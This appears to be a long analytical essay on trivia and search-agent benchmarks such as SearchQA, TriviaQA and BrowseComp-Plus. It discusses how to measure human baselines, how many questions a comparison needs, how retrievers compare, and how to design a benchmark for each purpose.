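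The model's 67.0 percent matches the students' score on SearchQA's one-word answers only by coincidence. The students had snippets and little time, while the model had no snippets and was tested on clues with answers of any length. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* tested no people. It mainly compares the model with IBM's Watson, which could answer 75.4 percent of the clues from its 2011 contest, and 94.1 percent of those on which its confidence was high enough to buzz.

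### How many questions a comparison needs

Comparisons between two systems, or between a system and people, also need enough questions to rule out chance. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger point out that many questions don't help with this. If every system can name the capital of Poland, a question about it can't separate them, and neither can a question that no system can answer. The informative questions are those that a system has a moderate chance of getting right. Mistakes in the stored answers to these questions do the most damage, because these questions decide the ranking.

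They simulated contests between two systems to find out how many questions are needed for the better system to win 95 percent of the time. If all the questions are informative, 2,500 are enough. If three quarters are too easy, too hard or faulty, a test needs 15,000. The required number also depends on how far apart the systems are. Approximately:

N = 2.7 × (a × (1 − a) + b × (1 − b)) / (ρ × (a − b)²)

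Here a and b are the two systems' accuracies on the informative questions, and ρ is the share of questions that are informative. For accuracies near 50 percent and a difference of 2.3 points, the formula gives about 2,500 questions when ρ is 1. It gives about 10,000 when ρ is 0.25, fewer than the 15,000 from the simulation, perhaps because the simulation covered only certain test sizes. Halving the difference between the systems quadruples the number of questions needed.

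The simulation treats the two systems' results as independent. In practice, both answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones, so comparing them question by question usually requires fewer questions. The simulated numbers are still a useful warning. SearchQA's 27,248 test questions are enough to distinguish most 2017 systems, but Quasar-T's 3,000 are enough to detect a difference of two or three points only if nearly all of them are informative.

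Strong language models make this problem worse. If two models both know the answers to the same 90 percent of the questions, at most 10 percent are informative. A test that needed 2,500 informative questions would then have to include at least 25,000 in total. Trivia editors reduce this waste by giving extra attention to the questions most likely to decide a tournament between the best teams. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger recommend that benchmark builders do the same.

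A reliable human score requires enough people as well as enough answers. If people vary as much as they did in SearchQA's mixed group, a team would need about 46 of them to measure the human score to within three points, since 1.96 × 10.43 / √46 is 3.0. If each person worked for 40 minutes, the test would take about 31 hours of work in total and cost roughly $460 at $15 an hour. Somewhat fewer people would be needed if sessions were longer, because some of the variation in the SearchQA scores arose from each person answering only about 47 questions. Skilled quiz players might charge more, but a proper human test would still cost little compared with commissioning new questions.

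### Running a human test today

Many benchmarks still have no human score, or have one with no explanation of how it was measured. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the papers behind 101 benchmarks of questions about images. Only 49 reported a human score, and only one of those stated a time limit. Text benchmarks may differ, but by this standard Dunn and colleagues described their test unusually well.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, has requirements that would also suit a trivia benchmark. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should describe the resources people could use and how the human test differed from the AI test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as experts' judgments.

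For a dataset like SearchQA, people and machines should get the same version of the clue, with or without its common words, and the same snippets in the same order. If a model reads only the first 700 tokens, some of the people should get only those too. The machines should get the *Jeopardy!* category if the people do.

Time is harder to equalise, because a program can read 50 snippets in a second. A strict time limit mostly tests reading speed. The builders could let people work until they are satisfied with an answer and record how long they took. Reporting accuracy after 30 seconds, two minutes and ten minutes would show how much of a machine's lead comes from speed. People would also need breaks, since Dunn and colleagues suspected that fatigue had lowered human scores. If a system runs its own searches, people should have the same search tool and a comparable number of searches.

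Since modern models know so much trivia, one human score is no longer enough. A better design would test both people and models from memory and with the supplied text. Each person would get different questions in the two conditions, so that nobody reads about a fact and is then asked to recall it. Researchers could then directly compare how much the text helps people and models. If people rise from 30 to 80 percent and a model from 90 to 93, the model has the higher score, but most of it comes from memory, so the test provides little evidence about which reads better.

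The choice of people matters as much as the conditions. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger repeat a researcher's remark that being better than the average person at brain surgery doesn't make a system superhuman at it, and they say the same of beating a distracted crowdworker at answering questions. They recommend recruiting people who are good at the task and enjoy it. One online quiz built for research was so popular that people played without pay, and fans made their own version after it closed. Skilled players can also point out faulty questions. Ordinary web users are still worth testing if the benchmark is meant to represent them, but their scores should be reported separately from the experts'.

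Before comparing machines with people, a benchmark's builders should try the questions themselves and keep score. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger call this a play test and argue that it quickly exposes unfair marking and hidden assumptions. Playing a few rounds of SearchQA would probably have shown its builders that people didn't know how many words to click. The builders could then have shown people sample answers before the test, much as the models had learned from the training set, and marked people and models by the same rules.

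## Judging whether the benchmark resembles a real retrieval system

Dunn and colleagues wrote that SearchQA "closely reflects the full pipeline" of a general question answering system, but they also classed it as closed-world. Each description fits a different part of the dataset. The snippets look like what a working system receives, but a system being tested never runs a search. Most benchmarks are realistic in some respects and artificial in others, so it makes sense to judge each stage of the pipeline separately.

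### A test in five stages

In ordinary use, someone asks a question, the system turns it into a query, a search engine looks through a collection of text, the search succeeds or fails, and the system composes an answer. One can judge the first stage by comparing the benchmark's questions with those of the intended users. For each of the other stages, one can ask whether a system that improved only at that stage would score higher. If a system that writes excellent queries scores no higher than one that writes bad ones, the benchmark does not test query writing, even if its text looks realistic.

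| Stage | SearchQA | TriviaQA | Quasar-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Television quiz writers | Writers for 14 trivia and quiz-league websites | Trivia writers of varying skill |
| How the query is formed | The builders sent the whole clue to Google once | The builders sent the whole question to Bing once | The builders converted the whole question into a query once |
| What the search covers | The web through Google, with about 50 snippets stored | The web through Bing, plus Wikipedia, with whole documents stored | Web pages from early 2009, with sentences or page openings stored |
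| What happens when the search fails | The builders dropped the question | The builders dropped the question from the main version but also released an unfiltered one | The question stays in the full set |
| How the answer is composed | A phrase of up to three words | A short phrase, with many accepted forms | A short phrase |

Writing better queries would not raise a system's score on any of the three datasets, because the builders wrote the only query for each question. Better searching would help only a little, by putting the stored text in a more useful order. Many researchers now run new searches for the old questions, but this creates a new benchmark with its own strengths and faults.

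Being able to notice failed searches would not improve a system's score on SearchQA, where every context contains the answer string, or on the full Quasar-T set, where abstaining scores zero, the same as a wrong guess. All three datasets do reward a system for picking the right short phrase out of conflicting text. Real retrieval systems have to do this too, though their users often want an explanation or a source as well.

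### The case for and against SearchQA

The text is the most realistic part of SearchQA. Its noisy snippets come from a public search engine, so they are almost the same input a language model gets when a program searches once and passes it the results page.

To build SearchQA, Dunn and colleagues used one fixed query per question, froze the results, and removed the questions whose searches failed. Freezing the results was a reasonable trade-off because live results change over time. The other two choices hurt the benchmark's realism more. A real system would miss some answers when its searches failed, and might find some of them by trying a second query, but SearchQA can't measure either effect.

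SearchQA is a realistic reading test for a system that searches once and happens to find the answer. The paper's label for the benchmark, "closed-world", describes what a score means better than the paper's claim about the full pipeline does.

### Rewriting clues for a fixed set of snippets

Buck and colleagues tried to study query writing on SearchQA. Their rewritten clues raised the F1 score of the reading model BiDAF from 34.6 to 45.6, but BiDAF searched the same ten stored snippets for the answer no matter how a clue was rewritten.

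Their rewriting program began as a translation program, trained on United Nations documents in six languages until it could translate English into English. They then trained it on about 1.5 million pairs of similar questions. Next, they used reinforcement learning, in which the program rewrote a clue, BiDAF answered the new version, and the answer's token F1 was the program's reward. Finally, a second network learned to choose among the answers to 20 rewrites of the same clue.

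For comparison, Buck and colleagues tested the translation program as it was before reinforcement learning, and a simple method that picked three to six related words from the clue. The table gives F1 scores on the test set.

| Source of the rewrites | One rewrite | 20 rewrites and a trained answer selector |
|---|---|---|
| Words picked from the clue | 29.0 | 42.8 |
| Translation program before reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 42.9 |
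| Translation program after reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 45.6 |

Most of the gain came from asking 20 times and choosing well among the answers. This added about eight points, even with rewrites that individually did worse than the original clue. Learning to rewrite added about three more points.

The program also adapted its barely English rewrites to BiDAF. It sometimes changed "dense" to "densey", which BiDAF could still use because it partly encodes words by their letters. A search engine that looks up whole words would find almost nothing for "densey". On a separate test of paraphrasing image captions, the program's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human wording, fell from 11.4 to 8.6.

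The experiment is good evidence that BiDAF was sensitive to wording. It provides almost none about which queries would work on a search engine.

### Agents that search many times

A realistic test now needs to account for search agents, which use the results of one search to write the next query. An agent may also open a whole page, follow up a name it finds there, or abandon an unproductive guess. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, averaged 17 searches per question on one benchmark and 42 on another.

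A dataset that stores one list of search results per question can't test whether an agent can revise its queries, because it has no results to return for a second query. In such a dataset, a failed search also counts as a fault in the data, but for an agent it is an ordinary step that should lead to a better query.

BrowseComp, from 2025, is a benchmark for agents that search the web. Its questions are hard for people and language models, but have short answers that are easy to mark. For example, a question might ask the agent to find a person who fits five characteristics. In the original version, the agent searches the live web.

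Scores are now high. A table in R&D World (2026), drawn from the developers' own documents, lists 88.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as a single agent and 93.3 percent for several agents working together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.4 percent. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 90.8 percent for the later Claude Opus 5 on a test it labels only "agentic search", probably BrowseComp.

A live-web score measures a whole product on a particular day. If one company's agent scores four points more than another's, the reason could be the model, the search engine, a change in the web between the two tests, or search-time contamination. This may not matter much to someone choosing a product, but a researcher who wants to know which part to improve needs a test in which they can vary each part separately.

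### How BrowseComp-Plus was built

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) moved the BrowseComp questions to a fixed corpus for this reason. BrowseComp supplied questions and answers but not the supporting web pages, so the team had to find those first.

They gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI model with web search, and asked it to list the clues in the question, with a web page and a passage to support each one. For 124 of the 1,266 questions, o3 failed to provide usable evidence. The team dropped another 137 because they could not download every page o3 had cited, in some cases because o3 had made up the address. This left 1,005 questions.

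Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence. They marked the words in each page that supported a clue and confirmed that all the clues together led to the answer. If the evidence was insufficient, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up on a question. 830 questions passed. When the students checked samples of one another's work, they agreed more than 80 percent of the time on average.

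They also marked every document that contains the final answer, even if only by implication. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has published, a personal web page that lists seven papers counts, even if the number 7 never appears on it. A filter that looks for the answer string would reject that page and accept an unrelated page with a 7 on it.

The team also needed distractors, meaning documents that look relevant but don't help. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team collected up to 100 Google results for each query. Many of these pages should match one of the clues but not the others.

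The finished corpus has 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,200 words each. A typical question has six documents with evidence, about three of which contain the answer, and 76 distractors. The agent writes its own queries, and the retriever searches the whole corpus, including pages collected for other questions. Better queries and better retrieval can therefore both raise the score.

BrowseComp-Plus keeps 66 percent of the original questions, about the same share as SearchQA. It dropped most of the others because their evidence could not be found or downloaded. The important difference from SearchQA is that an agent can still fail to find the evidence for the questions that remain. But the dropped questions probably include some of the hardest, since o3 could not find evidence for them even when given the answer. Scores on BrowseComp-Plus therefore aren't comparable with scores on BrowseComp.

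### What happened when the retriever changed

Chen and colleagues tested each model with two retrievers, the word-matching formula BM25 and the trained retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The models date from 2025 and are now far behind the best, but the comparison between retrievers is still useful.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with trained retriever | Searches per question, BM25 / trained |
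|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 / 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 / 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 / 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 10.6 / 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 / 0.9 |

The trained retriever helped every model, and most models needed fewer searches with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above Gemini 2.5 Flash with BM25 but below it with the trained retriever. With 830 questions, chance could produce gaps about this large, so the reversal may not be real. It is still a reason to test models with more than one search tool.

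A benchmark that fixes the query can also miss much of the evidence that better queries would find. Chen and colleagues ran each retriever with the whole question as the only query, as SearchQA had done with Google. The top 100 results included 4.7 percent of the evidence documents with BM25 and 47.7 percent with the trained retriever. GPT-5 wrote its own queries and received five results for each, or about 110 to 115 results per question. It found 61.7 percent of the evidence with BM25 and 79.0 percent with the trained retriever. With GPT-5's queries, BM25 found about 13 times as much evidence in roughly the same number of results.

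The models had much more trouble searching than reading. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents, it answered 93.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4 percent when it had to search. Qwen3-32B rose from 10.4 to 83.3 percent. These results make reading look a little easier than it is, because the models received the evidence without distractors. But the difference is so large that a test of reading alone, like SearchQA, would miss most of what separated good agents from bad ones in 2025.

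In BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues also asked the models to cite their sources, which allows some checks on how a system composes its answer. With the trained retriever, 91.8 percent of the documents o3 cited were among those the students had marked as evidence, compared with 20.0 percent for Qwen3-32B. None of the 2017 datasets requires citations, so a lucky guess scores the same as a well-supported answer.

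### Why retriever rankings differ between datasets

In Lee and colleagues' 2019 experiment, the trained retriever scored lower than BM25 on TriviaQA and SQuAD. On BrowseComp-Plus, a trained retriever outscored BM25 with every model, by about 6 to 22 points.

Trained retrievers have improved a great deal since 2019, which explains part of the change. Another part is probably explained by how people wrote the questions. SQuAD's writers and trivia writers often include words from the relevant page, but BrowseComp's writers had good reason to avoid them because they wanted questions that were hard to look up.

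BM25's performance depends more directly on how many of the page's words appear in the question than on whether the writer knew the answer, which is how Lee and colleagues explained their results. A writer who knows the answer can easily include those words, but can also deliberately avoid them. BrowseComp's writers presumably knew their answers too, yet BM25 did very badly on their questions.

A retriever that does well on trivia may do badly on vague descriptions, and vice versa. Someone choosing a retriever for a company's help pages should test it on questions that customers typed, because customers don't word their questions like quiz questions or BrowseComp's puzzles.

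### Snippets, whole pages and direct file searches

In Chen and colleagues' main tests, each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. For 86.5 percent of questions, at least one document had the answer in those tokens. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents still raised its accuracy from 35.4 to 43.6 percent, although it opened fewer than two per question. Qwen3-32B hardly opened any and gained only about one percentage point.

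Vuong and colleagues got better results by returning less text and choosing it more carefully. Their search tool, CORE, divides the documents into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens. It finds 300 passages that seem relevant, ranks them again by comparing individual words with the query, and returns the best-matching snippet from each of the top ten. The agent can then ask for more text around any snippet. If a later search finds the same snippet, CORE returns a short reference to it instead of repeating the text.

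GPT-5.4 answered 94.9 percent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions with the search tool CORE, and 84.7 percent with another tool that returned almost eight times as much text per search. Snippets like those in SearchQA are therefore still a sensible format for search results, as long as the agent can ask to read further.

Vuong and colleagues also tested how many questions an agent could answer from memory. Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, an open model trained for web research, correctly answered 4.6 percent of the questions without searching and 80.1 percent with CORE, so it got nearly all of its correct answers by searching. This may not hold for other models, since *LiveBrowseComp* found much higher scores from memory on the original BrowseComp.

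*Beyond Semantic Similarity* replaced the retriever with an agent that searched the stored files directly using ordinary command-line tools, for example by listing every line that contains one word and then filtering those lines for a second. The paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0 percent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions this way, compared with 69.0 percent with the trained retriever, and that the cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016.

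In a comparison on 100 questions, a smaller model answered 73 correctly by searching the files and 45 with the trained retriever, even though it found only 28 percent of the answer documents in the files and 57 percent with the retriever. Once it had found a useful document in the files, it could search that document for exact names and dates.

This method depends on having a small corpus. When the researchers doubled the number of documents to 200,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points, and the number of tool calls per question rose from 39 to 87. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5 percent. An outside agent can't search the whole web this way. The 80.0 percent result is good evidence about searching a company's shared folder, but not about searching the web.

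### Whether the results hold on larger collections

Chen and colleagues tested whether 100,000 documents were enough by adding about 9.7 million educational web pages. They describe the enlarged corpus as roughly ten times the original size, but by their counts it is about 98 times as large. With the trained retriever, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4 to 7.1 percent and that of Search-R1, another open model, fell from 10.4 to 8.3 percent. With BM25, both models' accuracy rose by a point or two. The trained retriever still outperformed BM25, so the team concluded that the smaller corpus was sufficient.

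That conclusion is reasonable for the ranking of the two retrievers but poorly supported for agents, because both models were among the worst in the study and ran fewer than two searches per question. The test could not show what happens to an agent that depends on 20 searches.

Vuong and colleagues provide better evidence from two related benchmarks with much larger collections. One has 232 questions and about six million Wikipedia articles. The other pairs BrowseComp-Plus questions with ClimbMix, a web collection built independently of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 used the same three search tools in all three tests.

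| Search tool | BrowseComp-Plus, 100,195 documents | Wikipedia version, 6.1 million | ClimbMix version, 553 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7% | 30.2% | 50.9% |
| OpenResearcher | 91.5% | 42.7% | 56.1% |
| CORE | 94.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% |

The tools ranked in the same order, which is reassuring for anyone who uses the smaller corpus to compare them, but their scores changed. With CORE, the score fell from 94.9 percent on BrowseComp-Plus to 51.3 percent on the Wikipedia version.

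Every tool did better on ClimbMix than on Wikipedia, even though ClimbMix has about 90 times as many documents. Size therefore can't fully explain difficulty, although Vuong and colleagues cite it as the reason the two larger collections are more challenging. ClimbMix was probably easier because it repeats facts more often, which gives an agent more chances to find them. The ClimbMix version lists an average of 117 relevant documents per question, many of which state the same facts, while the Wikipedia version lists fewer than two. The questions also differ, which may explain part of the gap.

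ClimbMix resembles the web more than the other two collections do. In BrowseComp-Plus, about one document in 20 is evidence for some question, because the team collected every document with a question in mind. ClimbMix was collected independently of the questions, so it supports few of them. The ClimbMix version includes only questions for which every step towards the answer could be confirmed in the collection, which left 57 of the 830. CORE answered seven more of these correctly than OpenResearcher, and the margin of error on CORE's score is about 12 points.

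BrowseComp-Plus has plenty of questions but little room for improvement. GPT-5.4 with CORE got only 42 questions wrong, so a perfect system would score just five points higher. The Wikipedia version has more room for improvement and enough questions to detect a large difference, but not a small one.

### What a stored collection leaves out

An agent on the live web must handle pages that change, disappear or fail to load. Chen and colleagues left out questions if they couldn't download every cited page, so BrowseComp-Plus under-represents this difficulty. A live-web agent must also use a commercial search engine whose ranking it cannot inspect, while a BrowseComp-Plus agent uses whichever retriever the researcher supplies, which is much simpler than an engine like Google. A stored collection also goes out of date.

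A fixed corpus can also make the task harder than it is on the live web, where an agent may find the answer through pages that the builders never thought of. If the corpus lacks those pages, a sensible query may return nothing useful, so a low score can mean either that the agent searched badly or that the corpus had a gap. BrowseComp-Plus limits this problem by including a checked set of evidence for every question, but an agent may still start with a reasonable search for pages that the corpus lacks.

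Vuong and colleagues add that scoring agents against short reference answers may not show how well they write long reports. This limitation also applies to BrowseComp on the live web and to all the quiz-based datasets.

### Trivia questions as a test for search agents

Researchers now often use TriviaQA's questions without its documents and have an agent search a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* does this, using TriviaQA alongside five other question sets. This setup corrects two of the original dataset's faults, because the agent writes its own queries and a failed search lowers its score unless it searches again or already knows the answer.

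Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, used TriviaQA to test whether an agent's skills carry over to new questions. They trained a small model with seven billion parameters to ask for feedback when its search seems to be going wrong. The same model also acts as the critic that gives the feedback. All the training questions came from 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. The paper uses "SearchQA benchmarks" as a general label for its seven test sets, which do not include SearchQA itself.

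Training raised the model's exact-match score from 44.8 to 84.0 percent on 2WikiMultihopQA, but only from 56.4 to 62.6 percent on TriviaQA. Its TriviaQA score fell to 52.6 percent after the first phase of training, in which the model imitated corrected searches. Part of the 39-point gain on 2WikiMultihopQA must come from the model adapting to that dataset, for example to the form of its answers or the kind of reasoning it needs. TriviaQA is also a weaker test of a search agent's strengths, because one good search is often enough to answer a question.

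The same model scored 7.7 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, 55 points lower than on trivia. A decent trivia score therefore doesn't show that an agent can handle a long search. The gap also shows how widely search benchmarks vary in difficulty.

Strong models can also answer most of TriviaQA from memory. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent by searching the Wikipedia files, while the best of the small agents with a conventional retriever scored 58. The higher-scoring system had both a better search method and a much stronger model, and without a score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory alone, readers can't tell how much the search added. Every score in that part of the study is an even-numbered percentage, which suggests that each dataset contributed only 50 questions.

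Liu and colleagues also tested larger models as search agents, and the best, GLM-4.7, got 73.6 percent exact matches on TriviaQA. Mistral reported a higher score, 74.9 percent, for its 14-billion-parameter model without search. The two tests probably differ in prompts and samples, so the comparison doesn't show that searching lowers accuracy. But if a model can reach that score without a search tool, the score is a poor measure of how well another model uses one.

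TriviaQA is still useful for developing small agents, which store less knowledge and have room to improve their scores. It is cheap to run, it has thousands of questions, and every team can use the same copy of Wikipedia.

### Choosing a design for a purpose

A builder should decide which part of a system the benchmark is for, and make the other parts the same for everyone.

| Purpose | Suitable design | What it cannot measure |
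|---|---|---|
| Comparing readers on messy text | Stored search results for each question, as in SearchQA, with failed searches left in | Query writing and retrieval |
| Comparing retrievers | A fixed corpus with evidence that people have checked, and the same agent throughout | How a commercial search engine would do |
| Comparing agents | The same corpus, tested with at least two retrievers | How an agent copes with a changing web |
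| Comparing finished products | Recent questions on the live web, with all products tested in the same week | Which part of a product caused a difference |
| Predicting how well a system will serve its users | Questions from those users, searched in the collection they will use | Performance for other users or collections |

SearchQA's method still suits the first purpose. It needs the fewest resources of any design in the table because a team runs each search only once. A language model given a page of search results also has much the same task as the reading models of 2017. A new version should keep the failed searches and give models credit for abstaining.

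For retrievers and agents, BrowseComp-Plus is a better model to copy than any of the 2017 datasets, mainly because people checked its evidence. Its 400 hours of checking would cost about $6,000 at $15 an hour, or roughly $7 a question. Checking simple trivia questions should take much less time, because most need only one or two documents. A team with more money should spend it on a larger, independent collection, and start with many more questions than it needs, because the collection may lack complete evidence for most of them.

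Companies that build search products need both a fixed and a live test. They can run the fixed test after every change to the model or retriever to see whether the change helped, and the live test less often to check that the improvement also appears on the web. If the fixed score rises and the live score doesn't, the developers may have tuned the system to the stored collection, as the rewriting program tuned its questions to BiDAF.
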